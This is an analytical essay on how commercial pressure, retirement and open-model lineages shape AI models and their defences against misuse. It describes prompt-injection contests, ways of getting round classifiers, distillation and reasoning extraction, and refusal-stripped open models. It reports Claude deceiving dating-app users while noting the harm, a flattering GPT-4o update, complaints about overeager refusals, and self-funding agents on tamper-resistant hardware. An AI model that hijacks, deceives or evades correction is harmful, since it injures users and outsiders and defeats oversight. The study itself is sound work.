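OpenAI's fine-tuned models, unlike a plant's cuttings, do not outlive the model they came from. A business can pay OpenAI to train a GPT model further on the business's own data, but the result runs only on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI shuts down every fine-tuned version when it shuts down the underlying model. A customised model that resists fraud unusually well would therefore be lost unless the business repeated the training on a newer model. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using an old model, in which case revenue directly helps to keep that model in use.

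### The return of GPT-4o

Customers can influence a model's retirement, as they did with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed access to older models in ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would come back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported its return for subscribers the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) and VentureBeat report that by 12 August it was available by default to everyone on a paid plan.

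GPT-4o lasted another six months in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the version closest to ChatGPT's left the API on 17 February. Two older versions should stay there until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice for these, and a user complained on its developer forum that this was less than the company's policy requires.

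Customers therefore delayed the model's retirement but did not prevent it. The figure of 0.1 percent probably understates how many people liked the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and most people use whichever model a product offers first. Still, in OpenAI's view, a small group of devoted users did not justify the cost of keeping it.

Those users had more influence on GPT-4o's successors. Many of them valued its warmth, and one wrote that it had helped with anxiety and depression. OpenAI says that such feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier or more enthusiastic style. GPT-4o's popular traits spread through redesign, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, while OpenAI was retiring the model.

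VentureBeat also reports one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o showed what was wrong with the model, which had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. If people grow attached to flattering models and campaign to keep them, flattery helps those models stay in service.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A retired model can also come back much later if someone keeps its weights. On 4 November 2025 (the date given in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of those it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their retirement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but points out that it makes the models' future depend on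 the company's survival, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic fails.

Like a seed in a seed bank, a stored model persists but does not grow or multiply. Its share of compute is zero, so a defence in its weights protects nobody. Unlike an extinct species, it can return with all its traits intact if someone runs it again. Developers can also use it as the starting point for a new model, even years later.

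Running an old model costs much more than storing it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic still kept it available, and The Decoder reports that its popularity made it a natural candidate for this exception. Anthropic has made no similar promise for later models, because its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. Popularity kept Opus 3 available for longer but did not lead to any new models.

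### Which traits customers reward

Customers clearly care about quality and price, but the effects of the two are difficult to separate. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. A model that cost 10 percent less than another had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use on average. Better models tend to cost more, so this small difference reflects the drawback of lower quality as well as the appeal of a lower price, and doesn't show that customers hardly notice prices.

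OpenAI argues that customers should consider the cost of a successful result, including failed attempts and human supervision. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a better one costs $1.50 and succeeds nine times in ten. Each success costs $2 on average with the first and about $1.67 with the second, even before anyone pays for checking the failures. Customers who reason this way will reward accuracy, unlike the customers in Pilgrim's simulated market, who paid the same for wrong answers. But swindlers can use the same calculation, which doesn't count harm to other people.

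OpenAI also cut the price of one of its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent in July 2026. If such cuts attract many new customers, selection will favour models that are cheap to run. A defence that needs a second model to check every answer would then make up a larger share of the total cost.

Results from the third quarter of 2026 show how hard it is to link revenue to a particular trait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower growth partly on the quality of its models relative to those of OpenAI and others, and mentions that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus. There were also complaints about data retention, and possibly a seasonal dip. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent, to $16.8 billion, while OpenAI's rose by nearly 50 percent. Anthropic earned about 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue before and after that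 quarter's growth. If customers were selecting against its models in that quarter, the effect on its share was very small.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 provides better evidence about a single trait. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had begun using "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal. The resulting model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but it did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it to everyone and began to withdraw it within days, after widespread complaints.

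Users' immediate approval favoured flattery, much as Cowen had expected, but the company then removed the flattering version, so approval in individual conversations did not decide the outcome. This was mainly a change in training rather than a contest between lineages, although the trial compared two versions and the company chose the one users preferred. The correction also depended on people noticing the flattery, which was so obvious that users joked about it. A model that flattered only slightly more than its predecessor might have stayed in service.

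Users also put pressure on companies to reduce refusals. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it listed "unnecessary refusals" and overly cautious or preachy answers among users' complaints. It was also working on a version of ChatGPT for adults, with fewer restrictions. Users are probably right that many refusals serve no purpose, and a model can lose those without becoming easier to misuse. But a user who gets a refusal can complain about it, while the potential victims of a fraud do not know that a refusal has protected them. A company that relies on user feedback will therefore tend to overestimate the harm refusals do and underestimate their benefit. Users' complaints are not the only influence on OpenAI's products, since it said in the same announcement that it was estimating users' ages to identify those under 18.

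### Families of open models

The clearest evidence of descent with modification comes from models that anyone can download and alter. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg built family trees of these models from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many of these records list a parent model.

One family tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. The original had 18 direct offspring: five fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies that need less memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own, and one had many more than the other. Some models thus leave far more descendants than others, as selection requires. The compressed copies are more like extra instances than successors, since people seldom build on them.

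To measure inheritance, the researchers compared the models' short descriptions, which include details such as task, languages and licence. They converted each description into numbers based on how often each term appears, giving rare terms more weight. Models from the same family were much more alike than models chosen at random, and close relatives were usually more alike than distant ones.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has 20 traits and three of them change at random in each of two offspring, each offspring differs from the parent in three traits, and the two usually differ from each other in five or six. If the same three traits change in the same way in both offspring, each still differs from the parent in three traits, but the two are identical. The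 people who adapt open models evidently tend to change them in similar ways.

Licences, which set the legal conditions for using a model, show one of these trends. In about 15 percent of some 320,000 pairs of parent and descendant models, the descendant had a different licence from its parent. When the researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, 84 percent of the changes went in the same direction, generally from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the same terms. The licences that most often replace it have no such restrictions, so some of these changes may break Google's terms.

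A licence's ban on harmful uses is a legal defence against misuse, and it can disappear as people build on a model. If each generation had an independent 15 percent chance of changing the licence, fewer than half of all lines would still have the original licence after five generations. This can happen even if nobody prefers the less restricted models, because the people who make new versions only have to leave the restriction out, just as some of them deliberately remove refusals.

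Other traits changed even more often. Nearly a quarter of models had a different task from their parent. Documentation shrank by about half on average from parent to offspring, and about 30 percent of derived models had text labelled as automatically generated. The family resemblances may therefore be overstated, because the same fine-tuning software may add the same words to different models' descriptions. The descriptions also cannot show whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests passes from parent to offspring.

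The study also does not show that particular traits cause a model to have more descendants. It finds variation, resemblance within families and very unequal numbers of offspring. These come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions, which also require a link between a trait and the number of offspring. Researchers could look for that link by testing many models for resistance to misuse and counting, a year later, how many new models people had built on each.

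They would also have to decide whether success means being used a great deal or being the ancestor of many models. In this collection, as among commercial models, the two are separate. The most downloaded model detects sexually explicit images, and websites may use it to moderate what people post. It is a defence that spread as a product in its own right. The model with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images.

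Unlike OpenAI's fine-tuned versions, open models can also outlast their developer's support. Once people have downloaded a model, the copies and any models derived from them can stay in use for as long as someone is willing to run them, whatever happens to the company that trained the original.

### Models that earn nothing from customers

Some of the most capable models have no paying customers. Axios (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than those they sold (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future models like them for internal use only.

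Models used only inside the company get compute without any sales, because they are useful to the developer or because the developer hopes to sell them or their successors later. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on OpenAI's serving software saved money on every customer request, and an internal model could do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

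Selection among internal models would favour whatever helps researchers and engineers. Customers do not use these models, so they cannot abandon them, and fraudsters cannot trick them into granting refunds. Customers' losses therefore create no pressure for defences. A developer still has reason to guard against theft of the model or misuse by its own staff, but it has to foresee these dangers because frequent small losses will not reveal them.

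A model that is too dangerous to sell will not spread through the market, but its developer may still give it compute for internal work and use it to help train the next generation. Traits that made it hard to control could then reach models that the developer does release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

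### Agents that had to earn their keep

At the opposite extreme, language-model agents in the Spore.fun experiment had to pay for the servers they ran on (Hu and Rong, 2025, *Spore in the Wild*). The agents controlled their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, and each issued a digital token that people could trade. Agents that did well could create offspring with altered versions of their traits, while those that ran out of money were supposed to shut down.

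This system is much closer to natural selection than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic. An agent's income paid for its survival and for offspring that resembled it, so no manager could spend the money on a different design. But people still supplied the language models, wrote the rules and bought the tokens. Offspring inherited something like a system prompt rather than newly trained weights, which limited how much they could differ from their ancestors.

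When an agent's income comes from a token, it depends on traders expecting the token's price to rise, which may have little to do with whether the agent does anything useful. This probably favours agents that attract attention, and much of an agent's success may be luck, as with Borel's coin-tossers. In laboratory tests, some AI agents have copied themselves to other computers without human help, but a copy that cannot pay for or steal compute will not run for long.

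Among agents with their own wallets, selection would strongly favour those that resist one kind of misuse. If a stranger tricked an agent into sending away its money, the agent could no longer pay for its server, and its susceptibility would tend to disappear with it. An agent that helped swindlers for a fee would face no such penalty, and could use the fee to pay for more copies of itself.

Such agents could also be harder to stop. Spore.fun used servers with tamper-resistant hardware, which is meant to keep even the machine's owner from altering the program it runs. This protects an agent's wallet from thieves but could also prevent a responsible person from correcting the agent.

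## Defences against misuse in deployed systems

If defences came mainly from customers' choices, commercial AI systems would resist misuse that costs the operator or its paying users money better than misuse that harms outsiders. Real safeguards only partly fit this prediction. As expected, developers work hard to stop attackers from hijacking their customers' agents. But they have also added safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, whose victims are mostly not customers, and kept them even though they inconvenience honest users.

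### Hijacked agents

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that someone's AI agent will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports 8,648 successes, or about 3 percent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

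Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports a test using 1,804 attacks saved from Gray Swan's contests. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5 percent against Fable 5, which came out less than three months earlier. The figure was 9.2 percent for the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the rest.

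Saved attacks are a fairly easy test, because they do not change in response to the model. Gray Swan therefore also built an attacking program that had practised on the same 40 coding tasks used in the test, and gave it 200 attempts at each. In a third test, agents using a web browser met attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with and without safeguards against prompt injection:

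| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, safeguards | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 0% |

In the coding test, automatic safeguards checked what the agent had read before letting it act. The browser test also checked the actions themselves. Even with the safeguards on, at least one attack worked against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 coding tasks. These coding rates overstate the usual danger because real attackers can rarely practise on the exact task, but an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people needs only a few successes.

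The coding test also shows that one defence can weaken another. Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests for dangerous help. When the classifier for cyberattacks flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64 percent of the requests in the coding test. Every successful attack was on the older model, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier, which was meant to protect outsiders, had therefore left users with a model that was easier to hijack. The two defences were linked, like accuracy and token use in Pilgrim's market, but here Anthropic had created the link. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

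OpenAI's results support the same conclusion, though its tests differ. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77 percent of those hidden in other content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust.

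Buyers cannot use these figures to judge whether Astra or Fable is safer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares the safety documents of four leading developers and finds that the developers use different tests and report different measures. Customers cannot reward the developer of the assistant that is hardest to hijack if they do not know which one it is. The improvement from one model to the next therefore probably comes more from developers' own testing than from customers leaving the weaker products.

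### Stolen accounts and copied models

Software gains access to a commercial model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes criminals stealing these keys from Anthropic's customers and using them to attack other organisations. One campaign against European political parties and media ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The thieves got compute at someone else's expense, and their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

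If a customer pays for the use of their stolen API key, the developer earns money from the theft, at least until the customer notices. The loss may therefore fall first on the customer, who has good reason to guard the key but has little control over the model. Fake accounts opened with stolen credit cards are more likely to cost the developer money, because banks can reverse the payments.

Unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor collects huge numbers of a model's answers for training, harms the developer more directly. Anthropic attributes such campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese developers, and gives these counts for five of them:

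| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These accusations and counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They suggest that banning accounts is a weak defence by itself. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

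Anthropic has also since changed Claude to summarise its reasoning, which makes the replies less useful for training a competitor. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, and holders of suspicious accounts may have to prove who they are. These changes fit the prediction well, since the company that bears the loss is paying for the defences.

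A model that another developer distils from Claude, by training it on Claude's answers, does not inherit Anthropic's safeguards and may lack defences of its own. Anthropic also reports that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Distillation can therefore produce a successor that has the abilities customers pay for but lacks the original's defences against misuse.

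The threat report also describes sellers misrepresenting which model customers were using, which would make selection by customers less effective. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its model Kimi. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap access to "Claude" but supplied a different model. Customers who judged a model by these answers would have rewarded or punished the wrong one.

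### What it costs to protect outsiders

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the same weights with some of those safeguards relaxed, and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to all users.

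*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that an earlier version of the system took so much compute that the cost limited its use. The newer system costs less because it screens all traffic with a check that takes very little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
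| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The compute figures come from Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The newer system refuses about one request in 2,000, compared with one in 263 before. Using less compute did not seem to weaken the defence. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. A reduction in compute this large could make such a defence worthwhile for many operators that would otherwise do without it.

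The safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models inconvenience users more. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, but at first they sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, even when users asked about their own blood tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced these substitutions by about 85 percent. Researchers in virology or drug development still had to use a weaker model or apply for special access.

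Programmers were affected too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a set of programming tasks unrelated to hacking. Some users had complained in July that Fable 5 seemed less intelligent. Its weights had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the safeguards overeager and notes that Opus 4.8 was still available on the old terms, so dissatisfied customers could switch models without leaving Anthropic. If only customers' immediate preferences mattered, Anthropic would have had little reason to launch Fable with such broad restrictions.

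The refusals trained into the model have improved much less than its resistance to hijacking. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful requests for programming help, ten times each, with the classifiers switched off. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of the time and its predecessor 90.7 percent. On harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, both refused 85.7 percent of the time, while the less capable Opus 5 refused 93.8 percent. This could happen if customers care about being hijacked but not about what other customers do. It could also happen if classifiers were increasingly blocking harmful requests, so that developers had less need to improve the model's own refusals.

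OpenAI's experience seems to have been different. It reports that Astra responds to unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at what it calls a "significant compute cost", but mainly to catch misconduct by the model rather than by its users.

### Misusers who go elsewhere

Anthropic's threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It shows which defences worked and what the misusers did next. Because Anthropic chose the most notable operations, the report doesn't show how common misuse is or how much of it goes undetected.

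In one case, a Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 real users. Some users confided that they were seriously ill. Claude occasionally identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so Claude could not detect the whole fraud.

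The studio was the operator, and it was paying for a model that followed its instructions. The victims were customers of the dating apps, not of Anthropic. The model's refusals did not help them, which is consistent with the prediction about misuse by operators. Anthropic stopped the fraud by investigating the accounts and banning them. It also passed information to Apple, Google and other AI developers. The company that provides the service carries out this kind of defence, so a copy of the model's weights would not include it.

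A second case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The service's developer then sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and added a test to check that questions Claude would normally refuse did not reach it. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developer had described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

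Zhipu behaved similarly when it tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic says its safeguards made the attempt so unproductive that Zhipu gave up. Zhipu employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

These are the clearest cases in the report of a defence affecting which model people use, and in each case the better-defended model lost users, though a few dozen researchers would have little effect on how much compute each model receives. The defence still succeeds if the alternatives are less capable. For instance, a researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. But if permissive models were equally capable, misusers would switch to them and spend their money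 there.

### Open models with the refusals removed

People who want a permissive model can also download one. Rescorla, a computer security expert, considers safeguards modestly effective for models that run on a company's own computers. But sophisticated users can avoid them by using open models, whose weights anyone can alter. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the best open ones, are roughly six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. If so, a refusal by the most capable closed model may delay some kinds of misuse by months rather than prevent them.

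Removing a model's refusals is far cheaper than training a model. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories of language models modified to weaken their safety features. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2 percent of unsafe requests, and a sample of 20 modified ones complied with 80.0 percent. Some modified models small enough to run on a good home computer complied as often as far larger ones.

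These 8,608 versions amount to less than half a percent of the 1.86 million models Hugging Face listed when Laufer and colleagues built their family trees. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different dates and cover different kinds of model. The top 5 percent of providers also account for more than 60 percent of downloads. Most people who download open models therefore seem content with the original refusals, or at least do not look for a version without them.

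Even a small share could do considerable harm, because one good altered model is enough for everyone who wants it, and no one can recall it once people have downloaded it. Many users may have harmless reasons for wanting one, such as writing crime novels or testing their own software, and download counts do not distinguish them from fraudsters.

Uncensored versions of open models come closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions than most commercial products do. Their lack of refusals is heritable, since models built on them usually keep it, and people choose them for it. But this selection seems to work within a niche, and uncensored versions have not become the standard form of open models.

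### Laws, investigations and the Grok images

Harm to outsiders affects developers mainly through law and reputation. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

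Unlike the rule in the liability example, neither law makes a developer compensate fraud victims, and both mainly address catastrophic dangers. But they require companies to write down what they will do and to disclose serious failures, which gives customers, journalists and courts information they can act on. Anthropic's procedures for complying with SB 53 and European rules include tests by outside evaluators, and Anthropic says the results influence its decisions about launching models.

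The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, could affect developers more directly. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). An investigation can therefore make weak safeguards expensive even without a fine.

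The xAI case is a better test of whether a scandal reduces a company's compute. Around the beginning of 2026, its chatbot Grok turned photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised images when users of the social network X asked it to. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this, and many had never used Grok.

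In January, xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. For a few days, subscribers could still misuse it, so the limit did little to protect other people. After further protests, xAI said it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission opened one later that month.

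In this case, harm to outsiders had consequences for xAI, and it added a defence. But in early January xAI also announced that it had raised $20 billion, partly to expand its computing infrastructure. A company can therefore gain a great deal of compute while its product's defences are failing in public. The investors had probably agreed to most of the funding before the scandal reached its height, so it is not evidence that they were indifferent. Regulators and critics seem to have affected Grok's behaviour much more than xAI's size.

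### Selection or foresight

The suspension of Fable 5 comes closest to a case of a weakly defended system losing customers. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 along with Mythos 5. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July.

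A flaw in a defence had therefore left a model without any ordinary customers for nearly three weeks. Yet the order did not favour better-defended competitors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and the order did not apply to them. The government seems to have acted because Fable 5 was so capable, not because its safeguards were worse than those of other models. Fable 5 came back with the same weights and a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but wrongly flagged more harmless requests. The defence thus improved through a repair made under pressure, without a competing lineage displacing Fable 5.

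Companies made other improvements before any comparable loss. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI has strengthened its own safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it first released a model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused a large training run until new security requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August. Customers abandoning badly defended models cannot explain these decisions, because the models in question were not yet on sale.

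Executives probably act early partly because they expect to lose money otherwise. A successful attack on a power station with Fable's help could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of large customers, so their foresight may be a response to the same pressures that would otherwise work through selection. Investors can similarly allocate compute based on forecasts, before any revenue exists. But such repairs are part of transmission. Selection in the stricter sense would require companies or models without these safeguards to shrink relative to those with them.

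Sales figures do not show that selection by revenue favours defences against misuse. Anthropic's revenue grew almost as fast as OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, when Fable's restrictions were widely known. Strict safeguards evidently did not prevent rapid growth, but nothing suggests that they caused it.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards and are on sale at the same time. They seem to offer a better comparison, although customers cannot freely choose between them because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos. Fable, which has more safeguards, can reach far more customers and presumably receives more compute as a result. The safeguards are therefore an advantage, but this depends on Anthropic's policy. If the company offered both versions to everyone, many customers would probably prefer the one that refuses less.

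Selection is easier to see among the attacks. One of the developers that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude sent it more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the developer then used the successful ones in a much larger campaign. Suspected Russian spies had AI agents monitor whether security products could detect their malware and modify it until it went undetected. In both cases, the attackers tested many variants, most of which failed, and reused those that worked. Developers repair their defences in response, so the attackers' methods may be under stronger selection than the models they attack.
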